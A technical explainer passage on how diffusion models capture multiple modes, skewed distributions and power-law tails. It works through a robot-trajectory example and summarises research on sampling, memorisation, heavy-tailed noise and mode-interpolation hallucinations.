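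With one variable, this deterministic path never changes the order of the samples, so the lowest 70% of the starting values go left and the rest go right. A real sampler starts from noise centred on 0 rather than on the data's average of −0.8, but at σ = 80 this raises the share that goes right only from 30% to 30.3%.

The weighted-average form also holds when the peaks are not Gaussian. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) derives it for the score of any two-component mixture, and *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (Wu and Cai, 2026) derives it for modes that lie on separate low-dimensional subspaces.

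The formula also shows that a network can learn the proportions more easily at σ = 2 than at σ = 0.5. With an even split, D(0) at σ = 2 would be 0 instead of −0.80, and many training examples would reflect that difference. At σ = 0.5, the denoisers for the even and uneven splits would differ only in the nearly empty gap, where few training examples fall. Dennehy and colleagues show that the mode weights can be recovered even when the score of the clean data hardly depends on them, provided that the scores at intermediate noise levels do depend on them. They also found that a badly chosen noise schedule can weaken this dependence and lead the model to exaggerate some modes.

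### When a sample commits to a route

With an exact score, the stochastic sampler runs the noising process backwards. The chance that a partly denoised sample ends in a given mode therefore equals the probability that it came from that mode, as Khilar (2026) proves in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* In the room example, r(x) is this probability for the right-hand mode. A sample at x = 1 has a 54% chance of ending on the right when σ = 2 and a more than 99.999% chance when σ = 0.5. Averaged over all noisy samples, r(x) is 30% at every noise level, which is why an exact sampler reproduces the mode weights.

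Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, measure commitment by copying a half-finished sample, letting the two copies continue with independent noise and checking whether they end in the same class. For the room, the formula for r(x) gives these chances of agreement:

| Noise level σ | 80 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies take the same route | 58% | 66% | 80% | 97% | over 99.99% |

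The 58% at the start equals the chance that two independent draws match (0.7² + 0.3²). Most samples' routes therefore become fixed between σ = 4 and σ = 1.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, found a sharp threshold for data consisting of two equally likely points at −1 and +1. At high noise, the systematic part of the stochastic sampler's motion pulls every sample towards 0, so early random movements die out. When ᾱₖ rises above √2 − 1 (about 0.414), the centre becomes unstable, so a small random movement to one side grows and moves the sample towards the point on that side. If noise is added without shrinking the data, the threshold is σ = 1.19. For points at −2 and +2, rescaled to ±1 before noising, this corresponds to about 2.4 in the room's units.

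They call this symmetry breaking, by analogy with a magnet that settles into one of two equally good directions as it cools. If the early movements die out, the early steps should matter little, and their experiments support this. When they started samplers partway through, from fresh Gaussian noise, image quality stayed about the same as the start moved later, up to a certain point, and then fell sharply. On CIFAR-10, starting late from a fitted Gaussian lowered the FID of a five-step deterministic sampler from 44.6 to 26.4.

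Unequal weights change how the second peak appears. With an even split, the single peak of the noisy density would divide into two symmetrical ones at σ = 2. With the 70/30 split, the peak starts near −0.8 and drifts left to become the majority route, while the right-hand peak appears separately, at about +1.35, when σ falls to 1.47. Khilar says this lopsided pattern is usual for real data. By σ = 1.47, two copies of a sample already agree 89% of the time, so a sample's route can be largely settled before a second peak is visible.

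For data with many dimensions, Biroli and colleagues place the transition where

Λ × ᾱₖ = 1

Here Λ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. The derivation assumes that this direction separates the classes and that the data form two equally weighted Gaussian clusters. When Λ is large, the noise at the transition is about as wide as the data in that direction. The transition becomes sharper as the number of dimensions grows.

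*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a ratio, the squared distance between two mode centres divided by v. When the ratio is far below 1, noise hides the difference between the modes, and when it is far above 1, it is obvious which mode a sample belongs to. In the room example, the ratio rises from 1 at σ = 4 to 16 at σ = 1, and most samples commit to a mode in this range.

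The distance between two whole trajectories grows with the number of time steps at which they differ. If two routes keep the robot 4 units apart for 25 steps, the trajectories are 4 × √25 = 20 units apart, and the noise levels at which the sampler commits to one route rise fivefold, to between σ = 20 and σ = 5. Noise masks a difference that lasts only one step until much later in sampling. Sampling would therefore tend to determine the route first and brief manoeuvres afterwards.

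Khilar observed a similar order in a model trained on CIFAR-10, after pausing 320 unfinished images at 12 noise levels and restarting each 12 times. The images settled into vehicle or animal at roughly twice the noise level at which they settled into a particular kind of animal. The number and type of steps also affected the class proportions. A 256-step stochastic sampler produced roughly twice the class imbalance of more careful sampling from the same network.

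The theoretical thresholds assume that the sampler has the correct score. *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* (2026) notes that they do not explain how a network learns that score in training, which is a separate source of error.

### A skewed distribution

The same mechanism can produce a distribution with one peak and a long tail. One example is the exponential distribution with mean 1, a reasonable first model for the length of episodes that can end at any moment. Its standard deviation is also 1, so standardising it only means subtracting 1. The smallest possible value is then −1, and the skewness is 2.

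Now add noise in the usual way, shrinking x₀ by √ᾱₖ. The noise is symmetric and independent of the data, so it adds nothing to the third central moment. The shrinking multiplies that moment by the cube of √ᾱₖ, and the variance stays at 1. Therefore

skewness of xₖ = 2 × ᾱₖ^(3/2)

This is 0.71 when ᾱₖ = 0.5 and 0.06 when ᾱₖ = 0.1. *On learning higher-order cumulants in diffusion models* (Aarts, Habibi and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The third cumulant is the third central moment, and for a Gaussian every cumulant after the second is zero. For n above 2, noising multiplies the nth cumulant by the nth power of the factor that shrinks the data.

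If the noising process does not scale down the data, these higher cumulants do not change. The third stays at 2 while the variance grows to 1 + σ², so the skewness, which is measured relative to the total spread, falls to about 0.000004 at σ = 80. Starting the sampler from symmetric noise therefore discards only this small remaining skewness, and the denoiser has to restore the skew of the original data.

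To find the denoiser, write the noisy value as y = x₀ + σε. By Bayes' rule, the density of x₀ given y is proportional to

e^(−x₀) × e^(−(y − x₀)²/(2σ²)) for x₀ ≥ −1, and 0 otherwise

Completing the square turns this into a Gaussian with mean y − σ² and variance σ², cut off below −1. The denoiser is the mean of this truncated Gaussian:

D(y; σ) = y − σ² + σ × φ(b)/Φ(b), with b = (y + 1 − σ²)/σ

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below b. At σ = 1, which corresponds to ᾱₖ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to D = y − 1 + φ(y)/Φ(y). The second row below shows the denoiser for Gaussian data with the same mean and variance, which is y/2.

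| Data | y = −3 | y = −1 | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −0.72 | −0.47 | −0.20 | 0.29 | 2.00 |
| Gaussian | −1.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

For the exponential data, the prediction is 2.3 above a noisy value of −3 but only 1.0 below a noisy value of 3, whereas the Gaussian denoiser shifts both values toward the center by the same amount. The prediction curve is nearly flat on the left, so samples pile up just above −1. It rises almost as fast as y on the right, where samples stay spread out and form the long tail. Power-law tails are harder to reproduce, and many theoretical guarantees, including Wu and Cai's, assume tails thinner than the exponential's.

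A network takes time to learn this asymmetry. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a denoiser on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it did equally well on real images and on artificial ones drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. It used the rest of the distribution's shape only later. The best denoiser for Gaussian data is linear, and a linear denoiser produces Gaussian samples. If trajectory models learn in the same order, one whose training is stopped too early would generate a bell curve centred inside the block.

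### How small the steps have to be

An exact denoiser is still not enough if the steps are too large. By Bayes' rule, the true distribution of a reverse step is proportional to the product of two factors:

q(xₖ₋₁ | xₖ) ∝ q(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) × q(xₖ₋₁)

The first factor is Gaussian because it describes the added noise. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* explains that the product is also Gaussian if the noisy data are Gaussian, as they nearly are at the start of sampling, or if the step is very small. A very small step makes the first factor so narrow that the logarithm of the second factor is almost a straight line across it, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line only shifts its centre. If neither condition holds, the reverse step can have several peaks.

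For the room the reverse step can be worked out exactly. Consider a sample at x = 0.85 when σ = 2, where the two routes are equally likely. The next position has a mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians as its distribution, one for each route:

| Step from σ = 2 to | Distance between the two centres | Standard deviation of each |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.9 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| σ = 1 | 2.99 | 0.87 |
| σ = 0.1 | 3.98 | 0.14 |

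Two equal Gaussians merge into a single peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. The step to 1.9 is therefore very close to a single Gaussian, the step to 1 has two peaks, and the step to 0.1 forms two separate clusters near −2 and +2. A model that used one Gaussian for this last step would centre it near 0, in the middle of the block, which is the same mistake as in ordinary regression.

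The steps need to be smallest, relative to the current noise level, during the part of sampling that determines which mode each sample ends up in. Deterministic samplers do not draw from a Gaussian at each step, so this condition does not apply to them in the same form. However, they assume that the prediction barely changes during a step, which also fails if the step is large.

### The expressive bottleneck

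Li, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Soft Mixture Denoising*, argue that the Gaussian step is a fundamental limit, which they call an "expressive bottleneck". Their argument has four parts:

1. A standard diffusion model uses a single Gaussian for each reverse step, and the network controls only its mean.
2. If the data follow a mixture of Gaussians, the true reverse step is also a mixture of Gaussians, with weights that depend on the current point.
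3. A single Gaussian cannot match such a mixture, however good the network is. For any error one cares to name, some mixture makes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence larger than that at every step, and some mixture does the same for the whole chain.
4. Guarantees that diffusion models can approximate almost any distribution assume bounded errors in the score. This assumption is therefore too strong, and the models may fail on complex data.

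The first two parts are correct, and the room example confirms them. The third depends on whether the noise schedule or the data is chosen first. If the schedule is fixed first, someone can pick a mixture that it handles badly. But a practitioner starts with a fixed dataset and can choose a schedule with more steps, which brings each reverse step closer to a single Gaussian. Li and colleagues accept this and say it is why diffusion models work well in practice.

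The fourth part does not follow, because it treats two kinds of error as one. Score error is the difference between the network's output and the true score. In the room example, the formula for D gives the exact score, so the score error is zero, yet a single Gaussian step from σ = 2 to σ = 0.1 still lands in the block. This error comes from the size of the step, and convergence theorems treat it separately from score error.

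To fix this, they make each step more flexible by adding a random input that alters some of the network's weights, so that each step becomes a continuous mixture of Gaussians. They prove that an ideally trained network of this kind can reproduce any Gaussian mixture exactly. On photographs of celebrities, the change improved FID from 11.29 to 6.85 with 100 steps, but only from 6.13 to 5.48 with 1,000. We would expect a smaller gain with more steps if the problem were mainly step size.

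They also trained both versions on a 7 × 7 grid of Gaussian peaks. The standard model blurred the peaks together even with 1,000 steps, while their version kept them apart and learned faster. This result is weaker evidence for the bottleneck, because steps that small should be nearly Gaussian. The standard network may have learned the score less well, and their version has extra layers that could have helped.

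*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* takes a similar approach but replaces the Gaussian in each step with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which can produce several peaks. It gets good images from as few as two steps. For trajectory generators, the issue matters most when speed is a priority. Lu and colleagues used 128 steps, so each step can make a smaller change than in Diffuser, which used 20 steps for walking robots.

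An ordinary GAN turns noise into a sample in a single pass. It trains one network to generate samples and another to tell them from real data. This training doesn't directly penalise the generator for leaving out a mode, so it may produce convincing paths that all go left. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each example into a random code and learns to reconstruct the example from it. Like a diffusion model, it is trained to maximise a bound on the probability of the data, which penalises it heavily for ignoring 30% of the paths. But if the codes for the two routes overlap, the VAE averages the routes and some paths run into the block. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* reports that, for images, GANs usually produce sharp samples but cover the modes poorly, while VAEs cover the modes well but produce lower-quality samples. Diffusion models usually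 do well on both counts, but need many more passes through the network.

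## What is proved about finite datasets and heavy tails

With an exact score and small enough steps, a diffusion sampler reproduces the data distribution, including the 70/30 split between the two routes. Real models learn an approximate score from a finite dataset, and theorems bound how far the distribution of their samples can differ from the true one. These bounds are fairly strong for separate modes and most kinds of skew, but much weaker for power-law tails.

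### Where the errors come from

A common measure of error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Yu and Yu (2026), in *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets*, show that for a diffusion model it is at most the sum of three errors:

- the error from starting with pure noise instead of fully noised data
- the error in the learned score
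- the error from stopping at a small positive noise level, because the score is hardest to learn near zero noise.

They analyse the continuous equation. A real sampler also has *discretisation error*, because it takes finite steps. The single large step that landed inside the block was an extreme case of this error.

The starting error is usually small. In the room, it raised the share of robots going right by only 0.3 percentage points at σ = 80, and it could not have changed that share by more than about 0.4 points. This is because the two starting distributions have centres 0.8 apart, so their total variation distance is about 0.8/(80√(2π)), or 0.4%, and running both through the same sampler cannot increase that distance. Doubling σ halves this limit.

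For the score error, the standard result is that a model whose score is accurate on average at every noise level produces accurate samples. In Yu and Yu's setting, where t is the variance of the added noise, this error is at most

½ × √( ∫ E‖learned score − true score‖² dt )

The integral runs over the sampler's noise levels, and E averages over noisy data. If the integral is 0.01, the total variation error is at most 0.05. A route with a 30% share then gets between 25% and 35% of the samples, but a route with a 1% share could disappear. The average also gives little weight to the tails, because noisy data rarely reach them.

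For Gaussian noise, the usual bound on discretisation error shrinks with the square root of the step size, so using four times as many steps halves the bound. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that theorists now understand well how errors spread through the sampler, and that the open problem is how networks learn the score.

### How much data separate modes require

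Many earlier theorems assumed that the data density never falls close to zero between modes. The room violates this assumption because no recorded path goes through the block. Wu and Cai prove a theorem without this assumption for data that lie on a finite number of subspaces (lines and planes through the origin, and their higher-dimensional equivalents), each of dimension at most k. Within each subspace, the data only need to be *subgaussian*, meaning that their tails fall at least as fast as those of some bell curve.

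Some simple trajectories fit this description. If the robot holds a constant velocity, its two starting coordinates and two velocity components determine the path, so paths of any length lie on a four-dimensional subspace. Paths with one turn at step 10 lie on a six-dimensional subspace, and paths with one turn at step 20 lie on a different one. Real dynamics are usually nonlinear and noisy, so real trajectories fit the description less well.

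Wu and Cai measure error by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If 5% of the paths have to move from −2 to +2, the distance is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Total variation would be useless here because samples that miss a subspace even slightly count as completely wrong.

Wu and Cai's method gets within a Wasserstein distance ε of the data using a number of samples that grows as ε^(−max(k, 2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in general. For comparison, the best general guarantee for smooth densities in d dimensions requires about ε^(−(d + 2β)/β) samples for a total variation error of ε, where β is roughly the number of derivatives the density has. The table uses β = 2 and d = 42, the number of entries in a transition of D4RL's two-legged walker.

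| Data | Error measure | Samples for an error of 0.1, up to constant factors | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspaces of dimension 3 | Wasserstein | 10³ | 8 times |
| Smooth density in 42 dimensions | Total variation | 10²³ | 8 million times |
| No structure in 42 dimensions | Wasserstein | 10⁴² | 4 trillion times |

The first and last rows come from the same theorem, with k = 3 and k = 42, so the saving does not depend on the change of error measure. However, the error bound includes a large constant factor, d × M^(3/2) for M subspaces, which is about 70,000 for 48 dimensions and 128 subspaces. Wu and Cai suspect that the factor d comes from their method of proof. They tested this case with 50,000 samples and two Gaussian peaks on each three-dimensional subspace. The error in the estimated score changed with the noise level as the theory predicts for three dimensions.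 They did not measure the Wasserstein distance of generated samples, which takes too much computation in 48 dimensions.

The proof uses an estimator that first identifies the subspaces, then estimates the density on each by placing a small Gaussian on every data point, and sets the estimated score to zero where there are too few points. This estimator is not a neural network, so the theorem shows that the data contain enough information to learn the modes, but it doesn't guarantee that a network trained by gradient descent will learn them.

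The samples must also be independent, which transitions from the same run are not, and each subspace must have a non-negligible share of the probability. Even then, a small Wasserstein error does not guarantee that the generator reproduces a rare mode. If 1% of paths went right and the two modes were 4 units apart, a generator that sent every path left would have a Wasserstein error of only 0.01 × 4 = 0.04.

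### Memorisation

A network that minimised the training loss perfectly would be useless for producing new trajectories. The loss averages over the n recorded examples x₁, …, xₙ, so the best denoiser for that loss treats them as the whole distribution:

D(x; σ) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with wᵢ proportional to e^(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²))

When the noise is low, the denoiser gives almost all the weight to the nearest example, so the sampler ends on a recorded path. Suppose the dataset contains passing positions of −2.0 and −1.9, and the noisy input is −1.97. At σ = 0.1 the denoiser predicts −1.955, a blend of the two, but at σ = 0.01 it predicts −2.000.

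Such a model would reproduce its dataset's mode weights and skewness almost exactly. But it would never generate a value above the largest recorded one, and its samples from a rare mode with two recorded runs would all be copies of those two runs. Marion and Wu therefore separate *novelty*, the absence of copies, from *fidelity*, closeness to the true distribution. A useful generator needs both, so it has to fit its dataset imperfectly.

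Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when copying begins. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, and counted a generated image as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second nearest. The images became good after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training photographs. With 1,000 photographs, training could therefore be stopped between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, when the images were good but copying had not begun. With 200, by the same formula, copying would begin at about 60,000 steps, before the images are good.

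Larger datasets delay copying because the perfect denoiser for the training set is very irregular at low noise, and networks learn smooth functions first. The delay does not come from repeating each example less often, since it still grew in proportion to the dataset size n when every training step used the whole dataset. The delay is also nearly proportional to n in diffusion transformers and text models. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), the training time before copying began grew roughly as n to the power 1.0 to 1.1.

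Larger networks memorise their training data sooner. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), the widest network memorised over 95% of its data within 4,000 passes through the dataset, while the narrowest had barely reached 10% after 100,000. If the dataset is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent all the examples and does not memorise them however long it trains. The thresholds will differ for trajectories, but training a large network on a small set of runs risks memorisation.

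Comparing the distributions of generated and real data does not reveal whether a model copies its training examples. Marion and Wu trained models on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Even as the model began to copy, the distance between the distributions of generated and training images stayed almost equal to the distance between those of generated and unseen test images. Detecting copies requires comparing each sample with its nearest training examples, and this check matters most when the training records are private.

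Marion and Wu also found that stopping training before the model starts copying does not guarantee fidelity. In their main run, the generated distribution moved closer to the data, then further away, then closer again, while the training loss stayed low. Separating the loss by noise level did not explain this pattern, and they did not see it on ImageNet.

### Skewed variables with light tails

Bounded variables are always subgaussian, however skewed. Examples include actions with limits, positions in a room and the lengths of episodes with a time limit. Wu and Cai's theorem covers actions with spikes at −1 and +1, even though their distribution has no smooth density.

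A small total variation or Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions does not guarantee the right skewness. Moving 0.1% of the probability from 0 to 100 changes the total variation distance by 0.001 and the Wasserstein distance by 0.1, but it adds 1,000 to the average cube. If the real and generated values all stay between −1 and 1, their average cubes differ by at most three times the Wasserstein distance, because the cube of a number in that range changes at most three times as fast as the number itself. Skewness is therefore reproduced most reliably for bounded variables, provided the generated values stay within the same limits.

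The exponential distribution is not subgaussian, because e^((X/s)²) has an infinite average for every s. But it is light-tailed under the common definition in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024), which requires only that e^(λX) have a finite average for some positive λ. Yu and Yu's results cover it, because they apply to any density whose tails fall at least as fast as e^(−c|x|^γ), with c and γ positive. For these densities, Yu and Yu prove that the total variation error falls as n^(−β/(2β + d)), up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for subgaussian data.

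For one variable with β = 2, this means that halving the error bound takes about six times as much data. For an exponential variable, the density's jump at its minimum is a bigger obstacle than the tail. The jump keeps β below ½, so halving the error bound takes more than 16 times as much data.

Power-law tails change the rate itself. An exponential distribution with mean 1 has all but about a millionth of its probability below 14. If P(X > x) = 1/x³, that range extends to 100, so a million samples are spread over a much larger region. With α = 3 and β = 2, halving Yu and Yu's bound takes roughly ten times as much data for one variable. For 42 variables, power-law tails raise the factor from 2²³ to about 2²⁰⁰. Yu and Yu prove that the best possible rate for estimating the score depends on the tail, but whether a better method could generate accurate samples from less data is still open.

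### Why Gaussian noise loses power-law tails

A function is *Lipschitz* if changing its input by any distance changes its output by at most L times that distance, for some fixed number L. If T is Lipschitz and Z is Gaussian noise, then |T(Z)| is at most |T(0)| + L|Z|. Extreme outputs therefore require extreme noise, which is too rare under a Gaussian for the output to have a power-law tail. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves a general version of this for *normalizing flows*, which are networks that turn noise into data with an invertible function. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) notes that networks built from linear layers and standard activation functions are Lipschitz. A deterministic diffusion sampler that applies such a network a fixed number of times is also Lipschitz.

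Adding Gaussian noise to data with a power-law tail does not remove the tail, so fully noised data still have one. The sampler instead starts from pure Gaussian noise, which has light tails. Hammani and Boyer (2026), in *From Global to Tail Convergence*, prove that even with the exact score, such a sampler has light tails at every moment before it reaches the clean data.

How much this matters depends on the starting noise level. In one example, the data follow P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, the score is exact, and a deterministic sampler starts at σ = 80. Values above 215 should occur once in ten million samples, and the sampler produces them about three quarters as often as it should. Values above 464 should occur once in a hundred million samples, and it produces them less than a twentieth as often as it should. Few trajectory datasets are large enough to reveal this shortage. At this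 setting, a visible shortage of extremes in generated data is more likely to come from the learned score than from the starting noise. With a lower starting noise level, the shortage begins at much smaller values.

### Whether heavy-tailed noise helps

In *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024) argue that models started from Gaussian noise miss heavy tails, and they use Student's t noise instead. They draw a Gaussian vector and divide it by the square root of a random number, so occasionally all its entries are very large together. A single setting, the number of degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are. The change takes as few as two lines of code in the training and sampling method of Karras and colleagues.

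They tested it on two variables from a US weather archive, the amount of liquid water in a column of air and the vertical wind speed. One Gaussian baseline first reshaped each variable to look more like a bell curve. Compared with that baseline, the best Student-t model reduced the largest gap between the real and generated cumulative distributions in the tails from 0.95 to 0.11 for water, and from 0.76 to 0.29 for wind. Despite its worse tails, the baseline matched the skewness of wind better, with an error of 0.13 against 0.21.

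Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, question the benefit. They compare Gaussian diffusion with a model that uses *α-stable noise*, which has power-law tails with an index α below 2 and therefore infinite variance. Their bounds on the total variation error have this form:

| Noise | Starting error | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | T^(−1/2) | does not grow with T |
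| α-stable | e^(−cT) | T × (error per step) |

In the first row, T is the final noise variance. In the second, T is the number of steps and c is a positive constant. More steps make the α-stable model's starting point more accurate but allow more errors to accumulate. Cherkaoui and colleagues construct a chain in which the errors never cancel. With a 1% error at each of 128 steps, 72% of its samples are wrong.

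The two bounds are not fully comparable. The α-stable model shrinks the data as it adds noise and the Gaussian model does not, which explains the faster starting rate. The Gaussian bound also describes a continuous process, so it leaves out the errors that accumulate over discrete steps. Cherkaoui and colleagues accept that the bounds do not show which model is more accurate in practice.

In their experiments on two artificial 150-dimensional datasets with power-law tails, each with 25,000 training samples, Gaussian models reproduced the most extreme values better than the heavy-tailed ones. As a control, they set every weight in the heavy-tailed networks to zero but kept the sampler. The Student-t model's tail score barely changed, so most of its tail came from the noise rather than from what it had learned. Heavy-tailed noise did better on other data. The α-stable model recovered the tail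 of rainfall in eastern US cities well, and both heavy-tailed models clearly beat their controls on the single variable of wildfire size.

They also tested whether heavy-tailed noise helps with rare modes, using photographs in 100 classes, the largest of which had ten times as many images as the smallest. Counting only images that a classifier recognised confidently, the best Gaussian model generated the 20 rarest classes at 56% of their true frequency, the α-stable model at 11% and the Student-t model at 6%. These results come from small networks, each trained once, so the ranking might change with larger ones. The results give no reason to expect that heavy-tailed noise would help a model generate rare routes.

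The papers seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. A model that is correct except in the largest 0.01% of values has a total variation error of about 0.0001, whatever the shape of its tail. Yu and Yu's guarantee for models with Gaussian noise is therefore compatible with Pandey and colleagues' claim that these models miss the tails. The experimental results do conflict on whether Student-t noise captures tails better, but the experiments use different data, networks and tail measures.

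Hammani and Boyer compare the two kinds of noise in Wasserstein distance. The starting error falls exponentially for both, provided both noising processes shrink the data. The tails differ because α-stable noise always produces a power-law tail with its own index. If the data's index is different, the generated extremes become far too large or far too small far enough into the tail. Cherkaoui and colleagues used noise with index 1.8 on data with index 1.7. At the one-in-100,000 level, this mismatch alone would make the extremes about 30% too small.

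α-stable noise has a tail index below 2, so it cannot match data with α = 3, but Student's t noise can. Hammani and Boyer's Wasserstein bound for power-law data does not apply when the two indices match, because it requires the data's index to exceed the noise's by at least 1.

### Correcting the tails separately

Another approach keeps Gaussian noise for the denoising steps but changes their starting points. *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) trains a normalizing flow to generate these points, then uses ordinary diffusion. It proves, without assumptions about the tails, that the samples converge to the data, and tests the method on artificial data with both heavy tails and several modes.

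Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Radial Tail Repair*, leave the trained model alone and correct its samples afterwards. They choose a distance u from the origin beyond which the size of a sample no longer depends on its direction, and fit a power law to the real and generated sizes beyond it. Then they stretch the generated extremes until the two tails match. If equal shares of real and generated samples lie beyond u, a sample of size r moves to

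u × (r/u)^(α_generated/α_real)

For u = 10, a generated tail index of 6 and a real tail index of 3, the method moves a sample of magnitude 20 to magnitude 40 and leaves samples with magnitudes below u unchanged. It improved the tails on artificial, weather and wildfire data with few extra samples, but errors in the fitted indices have a larger effect further into the tail.

Stretching also preserves each sample's direction, so it cannot restore a kind of extreme event that the model never generates. In trajectory data, doubling the state, action and next state together gives a valid transition only if the dynamics are linear, and it may push the action past its limit.

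## Experiments on mixtures whose true shape is known

When a generated trajectory resembles nothing in the dataset, it is hard to tell whether it is an error or a rare but valid event. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model on samples from a distribution they define themselves, usually a mixture of a few narrow Gaussians. They know the true density, so they can count missing modes, compare mode weights and identify samples that should almost never occur. They can also calculate the exact score and run the sampler with it instead of the network, which separates errors in the learned score from errors in the sampler.

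### Samples between the modes

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model with 1,000 steps on 50,000 numbers drawn from an even mixture of three Gaussians, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then generated 100 million samples from the model. Only about two in a billion draws from a Gaussian fall more than six standard deviations from its centre, so a perfect model would produce, on average, 0.2 samples that far from every mode. The trained model produced enough samples in the gaps between neighbouring modes to show up clearly on a logarithmic histogram. Aithal and colleagues call this *mode interpolation* and the samples in the gaps hallucinations.

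More training data, more denoising steps and a greater distance between modes each reduced the number of impossible samples between modes. Moving the third mode from 3 to 4 left far fewer samples between it and the mode at 2 than between the modes at 1 and 2. The same pattern appeared with 25 Gaussians on a square grid and 100,000 training points, where the impossible samples lay between nearest neighbours. Rotating the grid into a diamond rotated the lines of impossible samples with it.

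Different routes around the block differ at many time steps, so they are further apart than trajectories that differ only in a brief manoeuvre. A diffusion model should therefore interpolate between routes less often.

Aithal and colleagues traced the samples that appeared between modes to the learned score. At low noise, the exact score changes abruptly halfway between two modes, but their network learned a smoother curve. The difference was most visible in the last 20 or so denoising steps. When they ran the sampler with the exact score, no samples appeared between the modes.

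In the room example, a sample between the modes is a path that runs into the block. At σ = 0.5, the exact denoiser switches from the left-hand route to the right-hand one over a narrow range of positions. If the sampler stopped at this noise level and output the exact denoiser's prediction, about 5 paths in 100,000 would end inside the block. If the network had instead learned a switch ten times more gradual, about 570 in 100,000 would. A real sampler takes smaller final steps and would normally produce fewer such paths in both cases.

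Interpolation can also combine features that never occur together. In another test, each training image had one column each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape was present half the time. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did. These images were not blends of pixels, but a plot of the network's internal representations placed images with two squares between images with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. Such plots can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the Gaussian tests. The equivalent for a robot would be a trajectory made of realistic parts that no policy would produce in one run.

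The same smoothing is useful when the true distribution also covers the gap between training examples. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) showed that when training points are spread evenly along a line, a smoothed score makes the sampler generate points between them instead of copying them. If the recorded paths pass the block at −2.0 and −1.9, a user wants new paths at −1.95, but the same mechanism can also produce a path at 0, which crashes into the block.

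### Deterministic samplers

The choice of sampler changes how many impossible samples appear. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared two samplers on the same trained network, again using the grid of 25 Gaussians. DDPM is the stochastic sampler of Ho and colleagues, while DDIM is deterministic and can skip steps. DDIM left more samples between modes, even when it used as many steps as DDPM.

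They explain the difference by following samples through the last part of the process. A sample first moves onto the line joining its two nearest modes, then along that line towards one of them. The pulls from two equal modes cancel at the midpoint and nearly cancel close to it, so a deterministic sample there may run out of steps before it moves away. Random noise can move it away sooner. In one test, they started samples on these lines with nine DDIM steps left. Deterministic samples that began within 15% of the mode spacing from the midpoint became hallucinations, while DDPM had a much lower failure rate from the same positions. Adding a few noisy steps to DDIM also helped.

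Ashiq and colleagues prove their result for the exact score and use it to challenge the view that smoothing alone is the cause. But with the exact score and no numerical error, both samplers produce the same distribution, so almost no samples can end near the midpoint. In the room, fewer than one path in 10²³ would finish inside the block. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Errors in the learned score bring too many samples close to the midpoint, and a deterministic sampler then does less to move them away.

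Deterministic sampling can also distort the shape of a single mode. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* that deterministic samples bunched together more tightly than the training data. For a two-dimensional chessboard pattern, the histogram of these samples had sharp peaks that were missing when a stochastic sampler used the same network. They called this a *collapse error*. Unlike mode collapse, in which a model generates only some of the modes, it can happen within one mode.

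To find the cause of the bunching, Zhang and colleagues used a mixture of two equal Gaussians in many dimensions and compared the learned score with the exact one. The bunching began in the first denoising steps. Predicting the noise is easy there because the input is almost pure noise and the network only has to copy it. Yet wider networks, which did better at low noise, did worse at this stage. Networks trained only at high noise made no significant errors, so they conclude that learning the difficult low-noise task interferes with learning the easy one. A deterministic sampler then repeats nearly the same error at each step, which sends many samples along the same narrow path. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise, which disrupts this pattern.

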